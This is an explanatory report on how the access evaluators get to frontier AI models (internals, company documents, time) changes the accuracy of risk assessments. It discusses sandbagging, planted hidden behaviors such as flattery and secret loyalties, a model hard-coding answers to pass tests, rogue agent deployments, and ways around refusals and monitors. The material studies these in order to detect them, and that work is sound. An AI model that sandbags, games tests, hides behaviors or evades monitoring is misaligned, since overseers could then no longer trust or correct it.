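# How Evaluator Access to Model Internals and Company Information Affects the Accuracy of AI Risk Assessments

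## What can an outside evaluator be allowed to see?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what anyone can build at the time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all train such models and assess the dangers of their own models. Evaluators are people or organizations outside the company who check the developer's conclusions or reach their own. What they can find depends partly on what the developer lets them see. The developer may give them only the chat window available to any customer, or may also give them access to the model's internals, company documents and staff.

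An assessment can miss a real danger (a false negative) or report one that doesn't exist (a false positive). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, expect wider access to reduce both errors. Tools that use deeper access bring out abilities that plain questioning misses, and more time and context let evaluators rerun a test before they report a danger. This expectation is reasonable, but it is not yet a measured result. The evidence they cite for the deepest access comes largely from models whose internals anyone can download, because they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried such access on a closed model.

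### Risks, evaluators and kinds of assessment

The most familiar risk is misuse, such as using a model to plan a biological attack or break into a computer network. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the abilities that could lead to loss of control. Evaluators also ask how much AI is speeding up AI research, because a developer whose models do the research may have less time to notice a fault in the next model.

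Few organizations do this work. METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, tests what AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) can do on their own, and reviews developers' safety claims. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and announced its present name in December 2023. Apollo Research specializes in detecting deception by models. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, are government bodies. SecureBio tests whether models have biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

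The word "evaluation" covers jobs that need quite different access. In a model test, the evaluator gives the model tasks and records what happens. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside groups tested GPT-5 before its release for long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattack.

A review starts from the developer's own evidence. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide from the developers' industry body, calls this "confirmation". Reviewers may rerun a key test, ask whether a test measures what it is meant to, or trace the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss, a model whose internals it was about to publish. The company had trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible so it could learn what an attacker could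 turn the model into. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that training, so reviewers examined the methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed its procedure in response.

Some evaluators get access to much more than the published text. METR drew on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees for its October 2025 review of Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk (roughly, the risk that a model secretly undermines the work people give it). METR (2026) later reviewed an unredacted version of the report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

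An evaluator can also assess a whole company, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, including how they used and monitored AI in-house. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. The answer depends partly on how well each company monitors its agents, so METR could not have reached it by testing the models alone.

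Buck, in a LessWrong post, instead distinguishes generating facts from analyzing evidence. Capability tests generate facts, reviews of risk reports analyze evidence, and METR did both in its four-company report. Buck doubts that one organization should always do both, since the skills seem so different. The distinction matters for access because the typical failures also differ. A tester who sees too little of a model can overlook an ability, and a reviewer who sees too few documents can accept a claim that the evidence doesn't support.

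### One wrong answer, seen from inside

The technical vocabulary is easiest to explain with an invented example. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for 17 × 24 and gets 398. The right answer is 408. Either the model can't do the sum, or it can and is sandbagging, which means performing below its true ability when someone tests it. (With multiplication nobody would care. Put a step in the making of a virus in its place and the difference matters a great deal.)

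A model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called weights, which are set during training and then stay the same whatever question the model is given. The model turns each question into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer. This produces intermediate values called activations, which vary with the text. An evaluator who can read the activations may find a pattern that usually accompanies correct arithmetic, or one that usually appears when the model recognizes a test, even if the output is only "398".

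At the end of this process every possible next piece of text has a score, its logit. A standard formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$, the temperature, is a setting that controls how often the model gives unlikely answers. In a simple example, each number is one piece of text, 398 has a logit of 3, 408 has a logit of 2, and every other answer has a negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the model answers 408 about 27% of the time. At 0.1 it does so about once in 22,000 tries, so a tester who can't change the setting will almost certainly conclude that the model always gets this sum wrong. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the 27% from a single query, while estimating it from 100 answers gives a standard error of more than four percentage points.

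Many models also write out their working before they answer. In this reasoning trace, or chain of thought, the evaluator might see that the model calculated the product correctly and then wrote that high scores could lead to restrictions.

Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples, and it changes the weights. The evaluator could train the model on a few dozen correct multiplications and then test it on new ones. If the model now gets these right, it probably already had the ability, unless the training taught it. An evaluator can also use gradients, which show how much a tiny change to each weight or activation would raise or lower the score of a particular answer, to search directly for changes that make the model answer 408.

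### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three dimensions. Model access runs from black-box (send inputs, read outputs) through grey-box (some view of the internals, or limited fine-tuning) to white-box (full use of activations and gradients, with free choice of how to fine-tune). Information covers the training data, how the developer has set up the model for use, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. Time is the number of days the evaluator gets. Charnock and colleagues combine these dimensions into three access levels, each including everything in the one before it.

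| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers before release; versions from different points in training; a version without refusals; reasoning traces; safety filters on or off | Topics in and out of the training data; standing instructions and tools; the developer's assertions about its own tests; design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
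| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; choice of sampling method; probabilities of outputs; responses of the safety filters | Settings for tools, data access and sampling; detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning toward any goal the evaluator defines; the safety filters themselves | Detailed contents of the training data; the software that turns the model into an agent; full internal reports and transcripts; employees' access rules | More than 20 business days |

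They consider AL1 suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. They also match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. AL1 is labelled "minimal information", but it includes the architecture of the safety filters and figures on how well they work. It also allows 20 business days, far more than most published engagements have, so it is not the least that evaluators get in practice.

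In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought AL2 was "clearly within reach" for developers and treated AL3 as experimental. Four months later, Apollo Research wanted more than AL2. Its minimum included reasoning traces, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards, along with activations, which the access-level scheme reserves for AL3.

Generous access in one dimension only partly makes up for limited access in another. Output probabilities can save time, because the evaluator needs fewer samples for the same precision. A large set of internal documents is of little use to an evaluator who has only three days to read it. Even with complete information about the training data, an evaluator may find it very hard to discover a backdoor (a behavior that only a secret trigger sets off) by questioning the model.

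Developers have reasons to limit what evaluators can see. An evaluator can work out details of a model's size and architecture from output probabilities, and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. Leaked notes on how to get around a safety filter would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers or by having evaluators work on site.

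Their scheme is for tests of dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't cover talking to employees or trying out a company's internal monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues, 2026) covers both, through three channels for studying a company from inside: its infrastructure, its personnel and its documents.

### What "black-box" can mean

Two evaluators who both report black-box access may have had very different opportunities to test a model. An evaluator using the public product tests the model with its refusals and filters in place. If it refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the evaluator learns that the safeguards worked that time, but very little about what the model can do without them. Evaluators can avoid this problem with a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer any request, however harmful. Biology experts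 tested their own scenarios on a helpful-only version of GPT-5.

Access to an unreleased checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development, also gives an evaluator a chance to find dangers before customers do, but the version on sale may differ from the one the evaluator saw. Control over sampling is a borderline case. Charnock and colleagues count the choice of sampling method as grey-box access, although an evaluator with nothing more still sees only text. The multiplication example suggests they are right to set it apart, since changing the temperature alone reduced the frequency of the correct answer from one try in four to one in 22,000.

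Readers learn little from the label "black-box" unless they also know the details of the access. In a comparison of companies' outside testing, Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded black-box access to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most that Google had granted any evaluator. Google's outside testers also had black-box access to Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, and they could turn off the safety filters. OpenAI by default provides a model fit for public release, with deeper access where a test requires it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, recommends that everyone use the same black-, grey- and white-box terms. That would help, but the black-box category would need subdivisions.

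### Access since 2023

In the first half of 2023, ARC Evals tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release, but it then appears to have had no special access for about a year. Pre-release testing later became more common, but evaluators usually got only a short look at a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the developer is already using the model internally.

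Access has since become much deeper. By 2025 several evaluators of GPT-5 could read its reasoning traces, and in October of that year METR was interviewing Anthropic's staff. In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. By October 2026 a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

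The time evaluators get for testing has not consistently increased. miclchen compiled the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with an AI model's help and spot-checked some of them, so individual entries may be wrong. Many developers disclose nothing. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and spent three weeks on GPT-5 in 2025. In early 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of that model because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

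Access can also shrink. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK institute would not get to test the two companies' newest models.

The table below pairs each kind of access with a question it could help to answer.

| What the evaluator gets | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| The public product | Can an ordinary customer get dangerous help today? |
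| An unreleased checkpoint | Does the model show an obvious danger before release? |
| A version without refusals or filters | What could the model do if the safeguards failed? |
| Reasoning traces | Did the model fail, refuse or hold back? |
| Sampling control and output probabilities | How often would a rare dangerous answer appear? |
| Fine-tuning | Does the model have abilities that questioning doesn't bring out, and what could an attacker train it to do? |
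| Activations and gradients | Do the internals show signs of deception, or of recognizing a test, that the text leaves out? |
| Details of the training data | What dangerous material could the model have learned from? |
| Internal test reports and transcripts | Do the developer's conclusions follow from its evidence? |
| Staff interviews and internal systems | Do the safeguards work in practice as the documents describe? |
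| More time | Does a finding hold up when the evaluator reruns the test or builds a better one? |

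## How can we tell whether access made an assessment more accurate?

A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts anyone can check how accurate they were. An evaluator who calls the risk of an AI catastrophe "very low" gets almost no such feedback. Suppose the evaluator puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 per year when it is really 1 in 100. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99.9% under the first figure and 99% under the second, so such a year gives little evidence about which is right. Even a century without a catastrophe would be only about two and a half times as likely under the evaluator's figure as under the true one, and developers would have replaced the models many times by then.

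Many of the claims are also too vague to score. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra adds that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

Agreement with the final verdict is also a poor test. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. An assessment can reach the right verdict from weak evidence, but that gives little reason to expect the same method to be right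 next time.

### Errors, calibration and trust

The simplest measures are two error rates. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous models that an assessment clears, and the false positive rate is the share of safe models that it flags. To calculate either, someone has to know which models are dangerous.

Evaluators often give probabilities instead of a yes or no, so calibration matters too. An evaluator is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the models given a 10% chance of having a hidden danger turn out to have one. Calibration alone doesn't make an evaluator useful. If one model in ten has a hidden danger, an evaluator who says "10%" about every model is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped the developer tell which models are dangerous. Good access should lead evaluators to give higher probabilities to dangerous models and lower ones to safe models.

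An evaluator can become more confident without becoming more accurate, and deeper access can justifiably make an evaluator less confident. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, much of which had several plausible interpretations. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

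Public trust in an assessment can also differ from its accuracy. Charnock and colleagues treat trust as a separate benefit of access, since governments and customers may more readily believe a safety claim that outsiders have checked. In the October assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust, regardless of how access affected METR's accuracy. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one.

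### An invented example

The numbers here are made up, but the arithmetic applies to any test. Suppose 10% of models have some hidden danger. A black-box test catches 40% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. A test with deeper access catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Write $p$ for the share of models that are dangerous, $s$ for the share of those that the test catches, and $f$ for the share of safe models it flags. The chance that a model is dangerous after a clean result is then

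$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

and after an alarm it is

$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

It is easier to see what happens with 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous.

| | Black-box test | Deeper test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 40 | 90 |
| Dangerous models missed | 60 | 10 |
| Safe models wrongly flagged | 90 | 270 |
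| Safe models cleared | 810 | 630 |
| Chance of danger after a clean result | 6.9% | 1.6% |
| Chance of danger after an alarm | 31% | 25% |

Deeper access has made a "safe" result more reliable and a "dangerous" result less reliable. The share of models classified correctly is a poor measure of whether the assessment became more accurate, because dangerous models are rare. By that measure the deeper test is worse than the black-box test, since it classifies 720 models correctly instead of 850, but someone who declared every model safe without testing any would do better than both, with 900 correct.

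The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, gives the opposite ranking. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a dangerous model and 0 for a safe one, so lower scores are better. An evaluator who says "10%" every time scores 0.090. One who reports the probabilities in the table scores about 0.084 with the black-box test and 0.077 with the deeper one.

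Neither measure accounts for how much harm the errors do. The deeper test avoids 50 misses but raises 180 more false alarms, so it is worth using if a miss does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. That seems very likely for a model that could help someone make a virus, but it may not be true for a minor fault that would delay a release by a month.

All this assumes that the evaluator knows the test's error rates. An evaluator who believes the black-box test catches 90% of dangerous models, when it really catches 40%, will report a 1.2% risk after a clean result, when the true risk is 6.9%. That evaluator can be confident but badly calibrated, and can discover the mistake only by trying the test on models already known to be dangerous or safe.

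### Planting the answer

Researchers can train a known fault into a model and give the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the laboratory animals used in biology. Because the researchers know the fault, they can count how often investigators miss it, and if they include harmless models, they can also count false alarms.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 models built with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI agent investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools. It writes the same amount of text every time, so the researchers can change the tools and hold nearly everything else fixed, which makes this a very clean comparison of access. However, every model has a planted behavior, so the study does not measure how often the agent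 would wrongly flag a model without one. The agent also gets ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right, whereas a human evaluator who brought a developer ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, would not be considered fully accurate.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included harmless models and gave some of them odd behaviors to provoke false alarms. In the first phase of the main game, the investigators put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models. The rules required at least 90% on a sandbagging model for a win, and Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence. The larger problem is that the main game had only two sandbagging models. A team that caught both could still have a true detection rate as low as 16%, the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, so Taylor and colleagues give no general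 detection rate.

It's also unclear how much a planted fault resembles a natural one. Planting may leave traces that make the fault too easy to find. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested a set of the smaller AuditBench models and found that 15.2% of their outputs mentioned a fictional AI or company from the training documents. A tool that detects this leakage would score very well on the benchmark but might be useless on a real model. One commenter reports that a tool of roughly this kind finds 73% of the planted behaviors, more than any other tool tested. Other commenters think the evidence of general damage to the models is weak, and one of AuditBench's developers points out that the benchmark's main results come from a different, larger base model.

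The bias could also go in the opposite direction. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform directly, so the models could do so without writing out a plan. A model that developed the habit by accident might reason about it openly, and an evaluator could catch it by reading that reasoning. A comment on *Three types of model organism* sensibly suggests using separate models for two purposes, with worst-case models putting an upper bound on how hard detection could be and realistic ones imitating what might really happen. In AuditBench, the training recipe alone made a large difference. The agent's average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, so an average over all the types should not be used to predict success on the next frontier model.

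### Giving the same evaluator more access

Another approach is to compare two assessments of a real company by the same evaluator, the second made with more access. A change in the verdict might show what the access added. METR's work on Anthropic looks like a good example. After the May review, METR examined the corresponding section of Anthropic's August report with much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

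Access may not explain this sharper finding, because the models, the report and the public evidence had all changed between the two reviews. Evidence that arrived after the February report, including METR's own tests of the model, had already determined METR's view in May. METR also had some access for the May review, since Anthropic had given it some non-public material and it had seen more through other collaborations, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

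Two reviews of the same August report seem to be a closer match, but they differ in subject as well as access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal report for METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which was about models acting against their developers' intentions. The November reviewers also had extensive private data, but their review was about automated research. A difference between the reviews could therefore come from the question as easily as from the access.

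Even if two assessments differ only in access, a change in the verdict shows that access affected the answer, but the new answer isn't necessarily closer to the truth. An evaluator who receives a selection of reassuring documents will probably change their mind too. Evaluators could learn more from these cases by writing down their probabilities before and after they open the private files, and noting which evidence changed them. This would separate the effect of the files from the effect of six months' news, although it still wouldn't show which estimate was more accurate.

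### Borrowing a field with known outcomes

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, and the companies later publish the actual figures, so it is easy to measure the errors in thousands of forecasts. In October 2000, a US rule called Regulation FD banned companies from privately giving important information to selected analysts. Researchers can compare forecast errors before and after this change in access, but they have no equivalent comparison for AI evaluations.

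This result is hard to apply to AI evaluators. A company's finance department may already have most of the number an analyst is trying to predict, but no file at an AI developer shows whether its next model will deceive people. Analysts also learn from their mistakes every quarter, while AI evaluators may never discover theirs. Regulation FD took access away from people who kept what they had already learned about a company, which isn't simply the reverse of giving a newcomer access. Comparing forecasts before and after a single date also picks up the effects of anything else that changed in the market at the time.

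### Access rarely comes alone

Assessments with more access usually also get more time, staff and other resources. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of roughly two and a half METR employees worked full-time for eleven weeks on the October assessment and interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times. Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data. If the assessment was better than METR's earlier ones, the reason may be the documents, the interviews or the amount of time spent.

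The evaluator's skill matters just as much. One AuditBench tool lets the agent have the audited model continue a piece of raw text, outside the usual chat format. The agent never used the tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available, and its success rate was about the same as with ordinary chat, roughly 35%. When Sheshadri and colleagues added a second model to write varied prompts for the same tool, the rate rose to 58%. The agent had the same access to the audited model in both cases. An evaluator who gets activations for the first time may likewise find nothing useful in them for months, but that wouldn't mean activations are worthless.

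The amount of time evaluators have can make access look more or less useful than it is. Taylor and colleagues gave their team 160 person-hours without permission to train the models and then another 80 with it, so any improvement could have come partly from the extra time. But the team also ran out of time before it had tried training on every task, so the results understate how much the permission could help.

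The invented example shows how large such a mistake can be. Suppose the evaluators with deeper access also get extra weeks and use them to recheck every alarm. The recheck clears 80% of the flagged models that are safe and 5% of those that are dangerous. In the original black-box test, a flagged model had a 31% chance of being dangerous. Deeper access alone lowers that chance to 25%, and the recheck then raises it to 61%. A model with a clean result after the recheck has a 1.7% chance of being dangerous. Someone who compared only the black-box test with the final results would wrongly conclude that deeper access had doubled the chance that a flagged model is dangerous.

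A proper experiment would give the same models to evenly matched teams and randomly assign each team's access and, independently, its time. AuditBench comes close to this for access, but uses an AI agent instead of human teams. Running such an experiment with human evaluators and unreleased models would be expensive, and a developer would have to share confidential information with teams chosen at random.

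### Developers choose who looks

At present, developers decide how much access evaluators get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses private information. High-access and low-access assessments therefore involve different companies, models and dates, so comparing them could make access seem either more or less helpful than it is.

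Careful developers may be the most willing to give evaluators deep access. Those evaluators would then find fewer problems, and access would seem to make them lenient even if it had no effect. But if developers followed the advice of Charnock and colleagues and kept the deepest access for models with large jumps in ability, evaluators with that access would find more dangers because the models were more dangerous. Developers may also pick the most skilled evaluators for the most sensitive work, which would make it hard to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill.

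Companies can also influence which assessments are published. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it allowed publication and made no redactions. In its pilot study of four companies, METR offered a "silent exit" option, which let companies withdraw quietly, and acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced the design. Neither arrangement shows that a company suppressed anything. But if companies can withdraw quietly, readers can't tell from the published assessments how many others went badly and never appeared. By contrast, Regulation FD applied to listed companies whether or not they wanted their analysts to know less, although earnings forecasts differ from AI risk assessments.

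## Do weights and activations reveal what questioning a model misses?

As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading models mostly sent them questions and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that a rigorous audit needs more access than this.

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text can receive about 10<sup>47</sup> different prompts of ten pieces, so auditors who can only question it have to guess which prompts matter. If the model misbehaves only when it sees one odd phrase, they will probably never type it. With access to the weights, auditors can compute gradients and use them to search for prompts that raise the score of a harmful answer. They can also disturb the activations directly. If the model still behaves well, that is stronger evidence of safety than a pass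 on a fixed list of questions.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that gradient search is harder with text than with images, and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. Auditors without white-box access to a model can sometimes run a gradient search on an open model and use the resulting attack on the closed one. Several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way.

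Internals might also help explain a model's answers. A language model's explanation of its own decision often doesn't match the computation that produced it. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model tailors its answers to please users of different political views. By questioning alone, the auditor can only compare the answers it gives to users presented as liberal or conservative. Activations that didn't distinguish the two groups would be much better evidence of fairness, because a model can't respond to a difference it doesn't represent, but a capable model will nearly always represent this one. Finding it in the activations doesn't tell the auditor whether the model uses it.

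mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), written by a professional black-box auditor of algorithms, disagreed that black-box access was the problem and described the paper as academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. Black-box access may well be fine for a hiring algorithm, since the auditor can submit matched applications and count the rejections, but nobody can list the relevant inputs to a general-purpose model that way. But the argument for white-box access still needed a count of how many hidden faults auditors find with and without it.

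### How the tools work

A model's activations at one layer for one piece of text are a list of several thousand numbers, $h$, that a person cannot interpret directly.

A probe looks for one concept that the evaluator has chosen in advance, such as "this is a test". The evaluator writes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a test, runs the model on them, and averages the activations for each kind. In the simplest version, the probe is the difference between the averages:

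$$w=\bar h_{\text{test}}-\bar h_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The score of a new text is $w\cdot h$, the sum of the products of matching entries. In a toy model with two numbers per list, averages of (3, 1) for test prompts and (1, 1) for ordinary ones give $w=(2,0)$. Typical test prompts then score 6 and ordinary ones score 2, so a new text with activations (2.8, 5) scores 5.6 and looks like a test. A probe picks up whatever separates the two sets of prompts, so if every test prompt contains the word "exam", the probe may just be detecting that word. Taylor and colleagues tried probes in their sandbagging games.

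A steering vector uses such a direction to change the model's behavior. As the model runs, the evaluator replaces $h$ with $h+\alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and observes how the answers change. In the toy model, $\alpha=-1$ moves (2.8, 5) to (0.8, 5), which looks like an ordinary prompt. If the model now behaves worse, its good behavior probably depended partly on recognizing the test. Too large a change produces gibberish, and any change can have side effects, so careful experimenters also try random directions for comparison.

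With a sparse autoencoder, the evaluator doesn't have to choose a concept first. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, using only a few at a time. A common version minimizes

$$\Big\|h-b-\sum_i f_i d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

where $b$ is a constant and the strengths $f_i$ are never negative. The first term penalizes bad reconstruction and the second penalizes using many directions, so most strengths are zero for any given text. Each direction is called a feature. To find out what a feature stands for, a person or another model reads the texts on which it is strongest and gives it a name, such as "security bypass". The name is an interpretation and can be wrong.

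Newer tools describe activations in sentences. One such tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the model they wanted to study, one to turn an activation into a short text and the other to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals, but the texts also contain made-up details. Given a passage on Korean history, the tool named a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Anyone can catch that error by reading the passage, but a claim about what the model believed cannot be checked this way.

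Evaluators need different access for each of these tools. A probe requires only recorded activations, while steering requires permission to change activations. A natural language autoencoder is built from copies of the model's weights, so an evaluator who can only download activations would need the developer to build it.

### AuditBench

AuditBench, the benchmark of models with planted behaviors, compared most of these tools with ordinary questioning. Its 56 models, all built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, cover every combination of 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior using either 3,000 sample conversations that showed it and 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models to answer questions that had drawn out confessions without confessing. For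 half the models, they also used the confessions as examples of what to avoid, which made the planted behaviors harder to detect.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Each setup had 896 runs, 16 per model. Every setup included ordinary chat, and all but one also included another tool.

The investigator can choose the first words of the model's answer, make the model write the user's next message, or have it continue raw text. In the "many prompts" versions, a second model writes a varied batch of prompts and the investigator gets all the results.

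| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, many prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the answer's first words, many prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with prompts by the investigator | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

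The white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into likely next words. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. Honesty steering scored 11 points below chat alone on those models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. On conversation-trained models with the milder training, white-box tools made almost no difference. On models with the harsher training, the investigator's success rate was nearly four points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

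White-box tools look better in some individual cases. One document-trained model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when specific legislation came up. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which turned up features about AI governance and criticism of government. Activation oracles led to success in 14 runs, but two of the many-prompt tools each led to success in 15. Another planted behavior was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. No white-box tool helped the investigator find it, but making the model write the user's messages did, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

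No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the harsher training.

### Why extra evidence can make an investigator worse

In theory a new tool can't hurt. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove this for an ideal evaluator who has to predict a model's yes-or-no decisions:

$$0\le \text{accuracy with the tool}-\text{accuracy without it}\le\sqrt{I/2}$$

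Here $I$ is the information about a decision that the tool's output adds to what the evaluator already had from the model's answers and explanations. If $I$ is zero, the tool is useless, even if its output looks impressive. The difference is never negative because an ideal evaluator ignores a useless tool.

Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. Petri's transcripts also distracted it. Runs that read summaries of the transcripts questioned the model only about a third as often as plain-chat runs, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

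Sometimes the tool worked and the investigator still missed the behavior. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the known tests. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The investigator also misread some evidence in plain English. When Petri's summaries described a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, the investigator interpreted this as flattery.

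A poor result on AuditBench can therefore mean either that the activations contained nothing useful or that a small model couldn't use them.

### "Black-box" tools that most customers don't have

None of the three winning tools in AuditBench works in an ordinary chat window, so its results are not a reason to limit evaluators to one. A chat product marks where each turn begins and ends, and a customer can't remove the markers or write the start of the model's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues call the tools black-box because the investigator only sends and receives text, but on many products an evaluator would need the developer's permission to use them. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies the term even more loosely, to a method that amplifies differences in logits.

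Control over the prompt format doesn't directly reveal anything about a model's weights, so developers should give up little by granting it to evaluators. It does make refusals easier to get around, which is a reason to withhold it from the public but not from evaluators whose job is to find out what the model can be made to do. Evaluators who have only a chat window should probably ask for this control before they ask for activations.

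### From planted behaviors to real ones

The 58% success rate for raw text probably overstates how well the tool would work on a frontier model that picked up a fault by accident, since that model may never have been trained on a description of the fault. Half of the tested models had been trained on 40,000 documents about their own behavior, and a prompt without chat formatting can lead them to produce another such document. The tool's success rate on these models was above 80%. Across the many-prompt tools, the gains on models trained on conversations were modest and largely disappeared with the harsher training.

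Pando tests how useful a model's internals are when its own explanations may be missing or false. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain it. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The table gives the share of predictions it got right.

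| Extra evidence | Truthful explanations | No training in explanation | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Best gradient method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

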